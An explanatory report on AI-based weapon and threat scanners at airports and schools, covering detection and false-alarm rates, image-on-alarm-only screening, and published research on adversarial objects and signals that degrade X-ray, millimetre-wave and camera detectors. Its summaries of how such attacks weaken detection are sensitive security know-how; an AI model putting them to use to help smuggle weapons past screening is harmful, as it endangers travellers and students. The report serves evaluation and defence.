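# Deceiving automated weapon and threat scanners, and the risk that many fail at once

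## What automated threat scanners do and how they go wrong

An automated threat scanner uses software to examine a bag, a person or a camera image and raises an alarm when it detects something that resembles a weapon or an explosive. Airports have used these scanners for many years, at first mainly to find explosives in luggage. Over the last decade or so, a growing number of school districts have bought them, as have some hospitals, universities and transit systems, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, reports that no US federal agency tracks schools' use of these systems, though one supplier, Omnilert, claims more than 600 schools.

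Almost everything that passes through a scanner is harmless. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs passenger screening at US airports, handles more than 2 million passengers and 4.8 million carry-on items a day, according to its capital investment plan for 2024 to 2028. In all of 2022, it stopped a little over 6,500 firearms.

A scanner can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm on something harmless. Both errors happen by accident, but they can also happen because somebody has worked out how to cause them. Many sites buy scanners from the same few suppliers, so different checkpoints may have the same faults and be vulnerable to the same tricks.

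### One bag, from the sensor to the search

Suppose a backpack holding a laptop, a steel pen and a forgotten pocketknife goes through a computed tomography (CT) scanner. (The scores that follow are invented.) The scanner passes X-rays through the bag from many directions, and a computer combines the measurements into a three-dimensional image made of small cubes, each with a number for how strongly the material there absorbs X-rays. Nothing has searched the image yet.

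Detection software then works through the image. In recent products this is usually a neural network, which engineers train by showing it labelled images and adjusting it until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules for what a knife looks like. For each region that might matter, the network returns a category and a score, here between 0 and 1. The pocketknife scores 0.83 as a knife, the pen 0.64, and the laptop's hinge 0.12. A score of 0.83 means that the region resembles the training examples of knives more than a region at 0.64 does. It is not a probability, and it means little else unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes.

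The alarm threshold is the score above which the software raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.60, the knife triggers a correct alarm and the pen a false one. A report by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) on explosive detection in checked bags treats the software's whole output as one decision, alarm or no alarm. With only that output, the officer can't tell a region that scored 0.59 from one that scored 0.01.

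After an alarm, officers carry out alarm resolution, which TSA (2023) described in testimony to the House of Representatives as the process by which they quickly determine whether an actual prohibited item set off the alarm. They may view the image or search the bag. Here the officer turns the image on the screen, recognises the pen, cannot explain away the knife, and opens the bag. Pedro Allende, the under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, told Passenger Terminal Today that false alarms cause hands-on bag inspections and longer waits. Operators therefore have a constant reason to want fewer alarms, and adjusting the threshold is the most readily available way to get them.

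### The main kinds of system

CT scanners are the newest equipment for screening carry-on bags at American checkpoints. According to TSA's *Computed Tomography*, their images are clear enough for computers to detect explosives automatically, including liquid ones, and officers can rotate the images 360 degrees. TSA first tried CT scanners at a handful of airports in 2018. In April 2023, it chose Analogic to supply the smallest units, IDSS the middle size and Smiths Detection the largest (TSA, 2023). By 6 July 2026, a spokesperson told Afar, TSA had installed 1,162 scanners at 296 airports, roughly two-thirds of the more than 440 where it works. At current funding, TSA does not expect to have CT everywhere until fiscal year 2049, according to A4A's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026). A4A, the airlines' trade association, was asking Congress for the money, but the estimate is TSA's.

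Two-dimensional X-ray machines therefore remain in daily use, often in the next lane. They produce a flat picture in which the objects in a bag overlap. *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection in Volumetric 3D* (2020) calls the two resulting problems occlusion, where one object covers another, and clutter. The machine helps somewhat by colouring each region according to its density and rough class of material, which it infers from the X-rays that get through. However, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* points out that these arbitrary colours look very unlike what people are used to seeing. Software can search flat images as well as volumes, and much of the research on automatic detection has used flat images.

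MIT's *Walk-through screening system enhances security at airports nationwide* explains that body scanners send low-energy millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave, towards a person, and a computer makes an image from the waves that reflect off the skin and any hidden object. Recognition software then looks for metallic and non-metallic threats under clothing, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The officer sees a generic outline of a person with a mark where the pat-down should go. Each false alarm means an unnecessary pat-down. Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* reports that a TSA official told a House subcommittee that new software had halved the false alarm rate while improving detection. TSA also ordered newer machines from the German firm Rohde & Schwarz for some 2026 World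 Cup airports (Bielby, 2026, *TSA selects Rohde & Schwarz for passenger screening systems*).

Walk-through sensor gates look like metal detectors, but they have to tell a gun from everything else that people carry. The best-known maker is Evolv, a Massachusetts company whose gates stand at schools, concerts and sports grounds. People walk between two upright sensors without stopping or emptying their pockets. Software interprets the electromagnetic signal, and a screen shows the person with a coloured box over any suspect spot. In schools the gates often make mistakes. Blad reports repeated false alarms on spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles, and some districts have students hold their laptops over their heads as they pass. Schools can turn the sensitivity down, but Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant whom Blad interviewed, warns that they then risk missing the guns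 and knives they bought the gates to find. The gates also find guns. In March 2026 Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector flagged a loaded handgun in his backpack.

Gun-detection camera software runs on a building's existing security cameras and looks for a gun in plain sight. The best-known suppliers are ZeroEyes, Omnilert and VOLT AI. The software labels the objects in each video frame, and when a label is "gun" it forwards the picture to people who judge whether the threat is real before anyone calls the police. The whole process reportedly takes under five seconds. A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far that calendar year and that more than 160 had led to police apprehensions, not all of them arrests. That is about one in 25, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a correct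 alert may not lead to an apprehension and the figure leaves out guns the software missed.

### Counting the errors

Testers measure a scanner by running known threats and known harmless items through it. Suppose that they use 1,000 bags and plant a threat in 100 of them:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a threat | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless bags | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |

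The detection rate is the share of real threats that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Each rate uses only its own row of the table. Neither means much alone, since a machine that alarms on every bag has a perfect detection rate.

Lowering the threshold moves bags from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate rise together. A vendor who quotes a detection rate from one setting and a false alarm rate from another is describing performance that the scanner does not achieve at any single setting. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among everything screened. At an actual checkpoint, the base rate is far below the one in ten of this test.

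Research papers mostly report a different figure, mean average precision (mAP). The detector draws a box around each object it claims to have found, and researchers count the box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the real object well enough, often by at least half. They then slide the threshold from strict to lax. At each setting they compute precision, the share of alarms that were right (in the table, 90 of 135, or 67 percent), and recall, which is the detection rate under another name. Plotting precision p against recall r gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for one category:

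AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Averaging AP over all the categories (guns, knives and so on) and multiplying by 100 gives mAP, a score from 0 to 100.

Mean average precision (mAP) combines results across all detection thresholds, while a checkpoint uses only one. More false alarms lower mAP, as do more misses. If an attack lowers a model's mAP from 80 to 40, the share of weapons the model misses could therefore be more or less than half. Finding that share requires the miss rate at a stated threshold.

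### Errors that somebody causes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately designed so that a trained model misclassifies it. Such inputs exist because a network learns whatever patterns in its training images predicted the labels, and these may not be the features a person would use. A change that hardly matters to a person can therefore greatly alter the model's score.

The software gives each scan x a score f(x) and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold t. A hiding attack starts from a scan that contains a real threat, where f(x) is above t, and seeks an altered scan x′ that contains the same threat but has f(x′) below t. A false-alarm attack starts from a scan of a bag with nothing dangerous in it and seeks an altered scan with f(x′) above t. This gets no weapon through, but a person who can set off alarms at will can empty a school or close a terminal,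 and can also lead staff to stop trusting the scanner.

The difficulty of deceiving a scanner depends partly on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker can see inside the model and calculate how each small change to the input would move the score, then make the most useful change and repeat. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. At a working checkpoint, the output may be only a light that turns on or stays off, and each test requires presenting a bag to a security officer.

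An input made to fool one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. It happens because models trained on similar images tend to learn similar patterns. An attacker may therefore build a stand-in model, use full knowledge of its internals (white-box access) to find an input that fools it, and try that input on a scanner whose internals he has never seen. Transfer is never guaranteed and is often weak, but because of it, keeping a product's code secret is only a partial defence. It also matters when many sites run related software, since an input that fools one site's scanner may fool the others.

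Researchers have tried such attacks on X-ray detectors in experiments. Deceiving a scanner at a physical checkpoint is harder than altering an image file, because a traveller controls only what is in the bag and not every pixel of the image the scanner makes.

### Three ways to miss a weapon

When a scanner does not stop an attack, people tend to say that the AI failed. That phrase can cover at least three different failures, and they need different repairs.

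Sometimes a scanner misses a weapon because the weapon never comes within its view. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria, killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun detection on its cameras, but the system raised no alarm for his gun. A company vice president told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the gun "was not brandished within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". A camera can record without feeding the detection software, and Omnilert says it now recommends switching detection on for every eligible camera where feasible. The account is the vendor's, though news reports agree with it. If it is right, a better algorithm would not have helped, because the software had no image of the gun to analyze.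 The school had no traditional metal detectors, which critics of the district's security argue would probably have found the weapon at the door.

In other cases the sensor registers the object, but the software scores it below the threshold even though nobody is trying to deceive it. The threshold may be too high, or the object may look unlike anything in the training images. The manager of DHS's Screening at Speed program told Passenger Terminal Today that only a limited number of curated bag images are available for training carry-on algorithms, and that developers must be vetted to see them.

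The remaining possibility is the hiding attack described above, in which someone makes the software misread the object. A high detection rate in ordinary testing gives little assurance against this attack, because it is an average over the bags the testers chose. An attacker looks for the bag the system handles worst and brings that one.

The cause of a real failure is not always clear. In 2022 a student at a high school in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv's gates, and police say he later attacked a classmate with it. Public accounts contain no evidence of deception. It is harder to tell from outside whether the sensors picked up too little or the software dismissed what they picked up. The school replaced the gates with traditional metal detectors.

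### When officers see only the alarms

For most of the history of baggage screening, software has only advised the people who made the decisions. In 2013, *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* stated that the officer who inspected the image still made the final decision on a bag. In 2020, *Multi-Class 3D Object Detection Within Volumetric 3D Computed Tomography Baggage Security Screening* noted that the technology then in use did not automatically detect any prohibited items except explosives. When DHS tested software for detecting guns and knives at the Las Vegas airport in the summer of 2021, the software assisted an officer who still reviewed the scans, according to American Security Today's *S&T Funded Weapons-Detection Algorithm Studied at LV Intl Airport*.

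In image-on-alarm-only screening, officers see only the images that the software flags, so a bag that triggers no alarm passes through without anyone looking inside. Andrew Craig, a TSA official in Las Vegas, told Wyoming Public Media (2026) in January, "Soon our officers aren't going to have to look at every single image." He also predicted that the CT system would resolve some alarms itself before an officer saw them, which goes beyond the usual definition.

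Suppose the software misses 10 percent of threats and an officer who looks at every image misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same threat 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent of the time. Under image on alarm only, where officers see only the images the software flags, 10 percent of threats get through. (Mistakes in resolving alarms would add to both figures.) Now suppose an attacker finds a trick that hides a weapon from the software nine times in ten but doesn't affect how well officers spot it. If officers look at every image, 0.90 × 0.20 = 18 percent of these weapons get through. If they look only at alarms, the software is the only check apart from any random searches, and 90 percent get through.

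Assuming that officers and software miss threats independently overstates the benefit of having officers check every bag as well. A bag that confuses software often confuses people too, and officers who work beside a good detector may come to rely on it when it raises no alarm. When threats are rare, screeners also become more likely to call a bag clean, and they detect a smaller share of the threats that do appear. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airports counter this by projecting stored pictures of weapons onto the images of real bags. If a second look at bags the software has passed adds little, then dropping it loses little, and officers who see only flagged images may well examine them more carefully. The choice therefore depends on how many threats the second look catches. An operator can measure that before dropping it, and ought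 to do so for threats that someone has tried to hide from the software as well as for ordinary ones.

For years, some systems have operated without a person viewing every image. When TSA's body scanners gained recognition software, TSA explained that it no longer had to place an officer in a separate room to view the images, which it rightly presented as a gain for privacy. GAO's *Advance Imaging Technology* uses separate abbreviations for the older scanners with image operators and those with automated recognition. From the start, camera software showed staff only what it flagged. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun.

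European law already allows the same for cabin bags. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which applied from 1 April 2023, a screener must view every image from a plain X-ray machine. If the machine is an explosive detection system, approved software for prohibited items may analyse the images instead, but the screener must be satisfied about every alarm it raises. The regulation provides for three standards of such software. The European Civil Aviation Conference, which runs the common tests, had two developers on its public list in July 2026, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both at standard 1 (ECAC, 2026). Bielby (2026) reports in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that Smiths' approval covers alarm-only screening.

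Image-on-alarm-only screening, in which officers view only the images that trigger an alarm, is still moving from trial to use in the United States. SeeTrue's software was selected in May 2023 for laboratory evaluation with DHS's Transportation Security Laboratory, and then went through a field assessment at the Las Vegas airport, which Airport Technology reported in 2024. On 16 June 2026 SeeTrue (2026) announced that TSA and the laboratory had demonstrated its image-on-alarm-only system, connected to a CT scanner, in a field operational assessment of carry-on screening in Nashville. The announcement doesn't include the number of bags, the detection rate, the false alarm rate or a comparison with officers who view every image, and it doesn't mention any attempt to deceive the software.

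Three weeks later SeeTrue (2026) announced that TSA had certified its software for use with Analogic's ConneCT scanner, and that it was running in some lanes for pre-vetted travellers at Indianapolis and at airports in World Cup host cities. SeeTrue says the software sends results to the operator's screen, but its announcement does not make clear whether officers in those lanes still look at the bags that raise no alarm. Smiths Detection has also announced TSA certification for its own prohibited-item software.

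## Weighing the evidence that scanners can be deceived

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues defined adversarial examples, after finding that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. That finding concerned image files, but the effect can survive a real camera, even though such slight changes might easily be lost. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers misled a network with adversarial images seen through a cell phone camera. Others then confined the change to a patch that anyone could print and stick on an object.

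In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that they had optimised by computer. People see a turtle, but an image classifier labelled it a rifle in photographs taken from different angles. A false-alarm attack would have to work the same way, by making a scanner mistake a harmless object for a weapon.

The turtle test was very different from screening at a checkpoint. The classifier had to choose a label from a fixed list for a picture of a single object, whereas a scanner searches a crowded scene and raises an alarm only when its score for a threat passes a threshold. The turtle also fooled the classifier through its colouring, which an X-ray machine doesn't record.

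### Why paint does not fool an X-ray machine

An X-ray machine measures how much of a beam gets through whatever lies in its path. A thin slice of material, of thickness Δx, removes a fixed fraction of the beam:

ΔI / I = −μ·Δx

Here μ is the attenuation coefficient, which depends on how dense the material is and which atoms it contains. Over many thin slices, with a total thickness x, the losses compound:

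I = I0·exp(−μx)

I0 is the intensity that enters and I is the intensity that reaches the sensor. Suppose that μ is 0.5 per centimetre (an invented value). Four centimetres of the material let through exp(−2), or about 14 percent of the beam. A coat of paint with the same μ, a hundredth of a centimetre thick, lets through exp(−0.005), or 99.5 percent, so a pattern in the paint can change the intensity at the sensor by only about half a percent. The colours on an officer's screen represent types of material rather than paint colours.

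When a ray crosses several objects, their exponents add up, so a flat X-ray picture of a full bag is muddled. This makes threats harder to detect, but it also makes the scanner harder to deceive, because the attacker can't be sure what else will lie in the beam's path.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, call their work the first study of physical adversarial attacks on the detection of prohibited items in X-ray images. Because colour was no use to them, they optimised small physical objects to go in the same bag as the weapon. The weapon stays visible in the X-ray image, but the objects change how the network interprets the image. The team designed the objects using a detector whose internals it could see, then tested them on that detector and on others.

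### X-Adv on image files

The team began by digitally adding simulated objects to existing X-ray images. Their main dataset, OPIXray, has 8,885 artificially composed images of bags containing five kinds of blade. They attacked two general-purpose detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and two built for X-ray images of luggage, DOAM and LIM. The table gives each detector's mAP.

| Detector | No attack | Attack designed on this detector | Attack designed on one of the others |
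|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2 | 19.2 | 26.9 to 45.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 23.3 | 28.4 to 30.0 |
| DOAM | 74.0 | 23.1 | 38.6 to 55.1 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 22.5 | 39.3 to 53.7 |

Any extra clutter makes a bag harder to read, so Liu and colleagues also added similar objects that they had not optimised. These lowered the four detectors' mAP by 6 to 12 points, compared with 42 to 53 points for the optimised objects. Most of the drop therefore came from the optimisation rather than from a general weakness to clutter.

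On a second set, HiXray, which contains airport scanner images of everyday items such as phones, chargers and water, the average loss was about 30 points. Laptop detection hardly suffered. The authors suspect this is because a laptop fills so much of the image that a small object nearby can't outweigh it.

Objects designed on HiXray, which has no knives, also reduced detection on OPIXray, which has only knives. DOAM's mAP fell to 29.4, compared with 23.1 when the objects were designed and tested on the same dataset. In a digital test, an attacker would therefore not need the defender's images, or even images of the same kind of threat, to do most of this damage.

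### The same attack through a real machine

Digital tests tend to overstate how well an attack works. For the physical test, the team made 16 of the objects and packed them into boxes with belongings lent by staff and students. Workers then ran the boxes through a commercial scanner of a type common in train stations and airports. The team fed the resulting 80 adversarial images to three detectors it had trained on its own X-ray images.

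| Detector | No attack | Best case for the attacker | After small shifts | Random arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4 | 33.2 | 51.0 | 76.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 24.7 | 57.4 | 75.6 |
| LIM | 96.2 | 29.5 | 51.4 | 77.3 |

The attack worked best when the contents of the box lay in exactly the arrangement the computer had calculated. Small random shifts and turns restored between 18 and 33 points of detection performance, depending on the detector. A random arrangement restored more than 40.

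Travellers have only limited control over this. Bags tip over, their contents slide, and officers turn bags round or ask people to take things out. The result of a real attempt would probably fall to the right of the best-case column, but how far is unknown because nobody in the experiment carried a bag to a checkpoint.

Even the random arrangement left the detectors 15 to 20 points below their clean scores. Ordinary clutter may explain some of that drop. The physical results list no equivalent of the unoptimised control objects used in the digital test.

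Eighty images is a small sample for four kinds of blade. If the team divided them evenly, each kind had 20, so one detection more or less would change its rate by five percentage points. I would not rely on any single cell of the table.

The larger sample that the team published alongside this test supports the same conclusion. They packed 210 boxes and scanned each one clean, then again at four increasing attack strengths. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.7 on the clean scans to 73.0, 50.1, 30.8 and 27.5.

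### What a fall in mAP leaves out

The fall in DOAM's mAP from 91 to 33 doesn't measure how many knives got through. The main attack in X-Adv is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. If the detector labels a folding knife as a utility knife, its mAP falls, but the scanner still alarms and the officer who opens the bag finds the knife.

The untargeted attack also made the detectors produce more high-confidence false detections, which lower mAP without hiding anything. At a checkpoint, these might work against the attacker, since a false alarm on a bag with a knife in it still leads to a search.

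Liu and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, which aimed to make the detector treat the weapon as background. It caused DOAM to miss more threats than the untargeted attack did, even though it reduced mAP less. At a fixed confidence of 0.8, DOAM missed 1,632 threats under the targeted attack, 28 percent more than the 1,274 it missed under the untargeted one. Its mAP was 38.8 under the targeted attack and 23.1 under the untargeted one.

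Lian and colleagues argue for judging physical attacks by recall instead, the detection rate averaged over settings and categories. They also define an "attack success rate" as the share of a detector's score that the attack removes. If the score is mAP, the best physical result against DOAM is 1 − 33.2/91.4, or 64 percent, but this is not the share of knives that got past the detector.

### How far the "commercial systems" claim reaches

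X-Adv says in its ethics statement that existing detection models "(even commercial systems) are not infallible and can still be easily deceived". Its experiments support the narrower claim that images from a commercial scanner carry the deception well enough to fool research detectors. Vendors treat their detection software as a business secret, so the team used its own Faster R-CNN detector as the nearest substitute and did not test any vendor's detector.

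A vendor's product could be harder to deceive than the detectors in the study, because it may have been trained on far more images and may compare several views of the same bag. It could also be very similar to those detectors. If so, the right-hand column of the first table is the better guide, and every figure there is well below the clean score. Only a test on the product itself can show which is true. The researchers shared their findings with two X-ray security providers and an airport that uses such equipment.

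The threats in the physical test were all blades. A gun is bigger and thicker than most knives, so guns might also resist the attack better if the paper's explanation of why laptops resisted it is correct. That would need to be tested before anyone relied on it.

No officer took part in the tests either. The paper acknowledges that an attacker would still struggle to get a prohibited item through because human inspectors help to check luggage. That was a fair reassurance in 2023, but it depends on somebody looking at the bags the software has passed. Under image-on-alarm-only screening, nobody does. The countermeasures tested in the paper recovered only part of the lost performance.

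### Harmless objects that look like weapons

The false detections in X-Adv appeared in images that contained real blades, so they are weak evidence of how often someone trying to set off an alarm with a harmless bag would succeed. An older and cruder experiment provides better evidence. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made harmless objects that roughly resemble a firearm in an X-ray image, without optimising them against any model. They scanned 200 bags with these imitations and 200 with real threats, and ran six detectors over the images, each trained on two different collections.

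Those detectors had false alarm rates below 1 percent on ordinary test images and from 5 to 21 percent on the bags with imitations. The detector with the 5 percent rate, which the paper presents as a hopeful sign, flagged only 40.5 percent of the real threats in the same test. The detector that found the most threats, 85.5 percent, alarmed on 21 percent of the imitations. A more balanced one found 81 percent and alarmed on 11.5 percent.

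An operator might not consider all of these to be errors, since it is reasonable to search a bag when something in it looks like a gun. Repeated imitations are still a problem, because each one takes up an officer's time and anyone can make another.

The real threats in this test were undisguised, yet the detectors missed many more of them than they had on ordinary test images, where most detectors had found over 97 percent. The team had scanned these bags on a third make of machine, which wasn't used for any of the training images. The experiment introduced the imitations and the new scanner at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

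### Another scanner, another detector

Gaus and colleagues separately tested what happens when a detector moves between scanners. They call this transferability, meaning that accuracy carries over, not that an attack does. One of their image collections showed packed cabin bags scanned by a Smiths Detection machine, and the other came from a Nuctech machine in a metro system. They trained on each collection and tested on the other.

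Switching between Smiths and Nuctech images had little effect on the best detector. Trained on the Smiths images, it scored 85 on the Nuctech ones, compared with 86 for the best detector trained on Nuctech images. Trained on the Nuctech images, it scored 91 on the Smiths ones, compared with 88 for a detector trained and tested on Smiths images. Two other designs lost roughly three to seven points each.

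The same study reports good mAP across two machines but a poor detection rate on a third, perhaps partly because mAP depends only on how a detector ranks its detections by confidence. If a new scanner's images lower every confidence score by 0.2, the ranking and the mAP stay the same, but a threat that used to score 0.75 now scores 0.55 and falls below a threshold of 0.60. The study didn't test this explanation, and the bags differed too. An operator who moves software to a new scanner should still ask for the detection rate at the threshold the site will use, not for mAP.

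Later work is less reassuring. The EDS dataset was built to study this problem, and *X-ray illicit object detection using hybrid CNN-transformer neural network architectures* (2025) says its images come from three X-ray scanners that differ in specification and wear. Researchers train detectors on one scanner's images and test them on another's, which gives six combinations. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) report in *ALDI-ray* that a standard detector averaged 40.2 mAP over the six, with a range of 30.9 to 46.1. Of the ten item categories, knives scored lowest, at 16.5.

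They then adapted the detector by also training it on unlabelled images from the new scanner, which takes little extra work because nobody has to mark where the knives are. The average rose to 56.4, and the score for knives to 41.4. With a newer type of network as its base, the adapted detector averaged about 72.5. They give no score for a detector trained and tested on the same scanner, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the original shortfall came from the change of machine and how much from using an old network on a hard set of images. The improvement from adaptation suggests that the change of machine accounts for a good part of it.

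None of these experiments tested an attack on a second scanner, and the evidence on whether attacks transfer is mostly about transfer between detectors. In X-Adv's digital test, an attack designed on a different detector still lowered the target's mAP by 19 to 45 points, which was 37 to 88 percent of the drop caused by an attack designed on the target itself. Transfer can be far stronger in ordinary photographs. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, cites an attack designed for the YOLO detector that cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1 to 1.7. Attackers can use the full range of colour in photographs, so this result is more of an upper bound than a forecast for X-ray.

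X-Adv provides limited evidence on whether attacks transfer between scanners. The team calibrated its model of X-ray imaging on one commercial scanner and ran the physical test on a different scanner model, and the attack still worked, but this was only one pair of machines. If the detectors in the EDS tests perform so much worse when the scanner changes, attacks may well become less effective too, and an attacker who doesn't know which machine he will face has a harder job. He doesn't have this problem when sites run the same software on the same scanner model.

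These results all concern flat images. CT should make some difference, because objects that overlap in a flat image can be separated in the volume. But that may not stop an attack like X-Adv, whose objects worked without covering the weapon. The neural network that searches a CT volume has also learned its patterns from examples, just like one that searches a flat image. Without an experiment, we can't tell whether these attacks would work on CT scanners.

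### Body scanners

In 2014 Keaton Mowery and colleagues published a security analysis of a full-body X-ray scanner. Liu and colleagues note that its attacks did not target neural networks. The body scanners now in American airports use millimetre waves instead. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) attacked the step in which the computer turns the reflected waves into an image. In their scenario, someone near the scanner transmits a signal that the receiver mixes up with the true echo, and the computer reconstructs a false image.

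If this worked at a checkpoint, having an officer look at every image would not help, because the image itself would be wrong. In that respect it would be worse than the attacks in X-Adv, which leave the weapon in the image for an officer to find.

The team recorded signals from about ten laboratory targets and some 40,000 attack signals, and simulated the rest. They tested ten reconstruction algorithms, five classical and five based on deep learning, and scored the images by structural similarity, which reaches 1 when two images match. When the attacker wanted a blank image, the classical algorithms produced images that scored 0.85 against the blank and 0.13 against the true picture. For the deep-learning algorithms the scores were 0.57 and 0.18, and the attack needed far more power. When the team capped the power, the deep-learning algorithms produced images closer to the truth than to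 the blank, while most of the classical ones still failed.

That last finding surprised the authors, since people usually expect neural networks to be the fragile part. But three of the five deep-learning algorithms had trained on simulated data and worked only on such data, so the tests of the two groups were not quite the same.

The study generously assumes that the attacker knows where the scanner's sensor is at each moment, what it transmits and what it receives. The researchers defend this as a worst case. They had to simulate the attack because cheap hardware can't synchronise closely enough with a scanner, and a high-resolution image on a laboratory rig can take hours. The tests involved no working airport scanner, recognition software or officer. A blank image would also look very strange where a traveller should be standing, though the researchers also managed to swap one target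 for another. The study is a good reason for manufacturers to check their machines, but it is weak evidence that anyone could deceive a scanner in service.

### Cameras that look for guns

There is plenty of research on attacking cameras, but it has concentrated on targets other than guns. Lian and colleagues gathered 23 physical attacks and ran them against 48 object detectors in a driving simulator, in more than 8,000 evaluations. All 23 target the detection of vehicles, people or traffic signs.

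The closest related work is on hiding people. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a printed pattern that made a person detector overlook whoever was holding it, and the pattern also worked when they filmed the scene with a camera. This shows that surveillance software can be vulnerable to a hiding attack in the physical world. The same approach may not hide a gun, which is much smaller than a person, moves, and is partly covered by a hand.

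Those same features make guns hard to detect even when nobody is trying to deceive the software. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists poor video quality, the small size of guns in the frame, changing light and the resemblance of guns to other objects, and concludes that existing methods often fall short on accuracy and robustness in real settings. For a school that runs such software, ordinary misses are probably the larger worry. The turtle is a reason to take deliberately caused false alarms seriously too, and the main protection against them is the people who review each picture before anyone calls the police.

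Comparing results across these studies can be misleading. Lian and colleagues ran their benchmark in an existing simulator because two physical tests never have the same light, shadows and viewing angle, all of which can change a detector's output. Tests on bags have the same problem, so the difference between a 50-point drop in one laboratory and a 30-point drop in another may reflect how the two teams packed their boxes.

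### From the laboratory to a checkpoint

Experiments showing that scanners can be deceived don't establish that anyone has done it in practice. Liu and colleagues and Dorje and colleagues both describe a hypothetical attacker at an airport, and neither team bases its case on an incident in which someone deceived a working scanner. The failures at Antioch and Utica aren't evidence of such an attack either, since public accounts of them contain no sign of deception.

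The best argument for treating these attacks as a minor risk today is that people smuggling weapons have simpler options, such as a door with no scanner, so for most of them optimising an attack isn't worth the effort. This argument gets weaker as software takes over more of the decision, because the reward for deceiving the software goes up.

The lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Staff would notice a false-alarm attack, even if they blamed a faulty machine, but a successful hiding attack raises no alarm. At a site that uses image on alarm only, staff would learn of the failure only if the weapon turned up later and somebody had kept the scan.

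## Testing a scanner against people who try to deceive it

A successful hiding attack raises no alarm, so an operator has to stage one to learn whether its scanner would miss it. The operator first lists who might attack and checks what laboratory tests have already established about the machine. It then runs a trial at the site, covert tests, and repeat tests after every software update. Airport regulators already do much of this, but mostly with threats that the testers chose in advance, whereas a real attacker can choose one after learning how the scanner behaves.

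### Who might attack

A claim that a scanner "resists deception" means little without a description of the attacker. A scanner that defeats a teenager who has watched a few bags go through may well fail against an engineer with a copy of the detection software. The test plan should therefore record what the attacker knows, whether they could practise on the same equipment, how many attempts they would get before somebody stopped them, and whether they want the scanner to miss a threat or produce a flood of alarms.

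Attackers' ability to practice deserves the most thought. An attacker gets few attempts at a checkpoint, but one who has the same scanner in private can try as many times as they like without anyone seeing the failures.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Practice | Aim | Test that represents them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone carrying a weapon with no plan for the scanner | None | None | A miss | Ordinary weapons in ordinary bags |
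| Regular visitor, such as a student or employee | Has seen what sets off alarms | A few risky tries | Either | Testers who may watch the lane and come back several times |
| Hoaxer | Little | Easy, since the items are harmless | A flood of alarms | Harmless items that resemble threats, with the staff's response timed |
| Skilled group with similar software | Black-box | Unlimited, on a stand-in model | A miss | Attacks designed on another detector and then tried on this one |
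| Insider, or a group that has the product itself | White-box | Unlimited | Either | Attacks designed with the vendor's cooperation |

A school district should start at the top of this table and test its gates with ordinary knives before it pays for white-box testing. An airport has reason to work through every row.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also known as AI 100-2, provides a common vocabulary for attacks. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that writes technical guidance, and it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST would call a hiding attack an evasion attack, and a deliberate flood of alarms is closest to what it calls an availability attack. The report also covers poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data that a model learns from. Sending test bags through a checkpoint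 is unlikely to reveal poisoning, so the buyer has to ask the vendor where the training images come from and who can add to them.

NIST's document is a classification and gives no pass mark or test procedure for X-ray machines or gun-detecting cameras. DHS's 2024 guidelines on AI in critical infrastructure are equally general. They distinguish attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and design failures. This is a useful checklist, but an operator still has to decide which bags and weapons to test and how many trials to run.

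### Certification in Europe

European states once tested security equipment separately. According to Peral Pecharromán (2014), in *ECAC Common Evaluation Process of Security Equipment*, some states had no test centre, national centres used different methods, and manufacturers faced a complicated and costly round of tests. The Common Evaluation Process replaced much of this with a shared laboratory programme. Six test centres in Europe and the Transportation Security Laboratory in the United States now take part. TSA joined in June 2025, according to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*.

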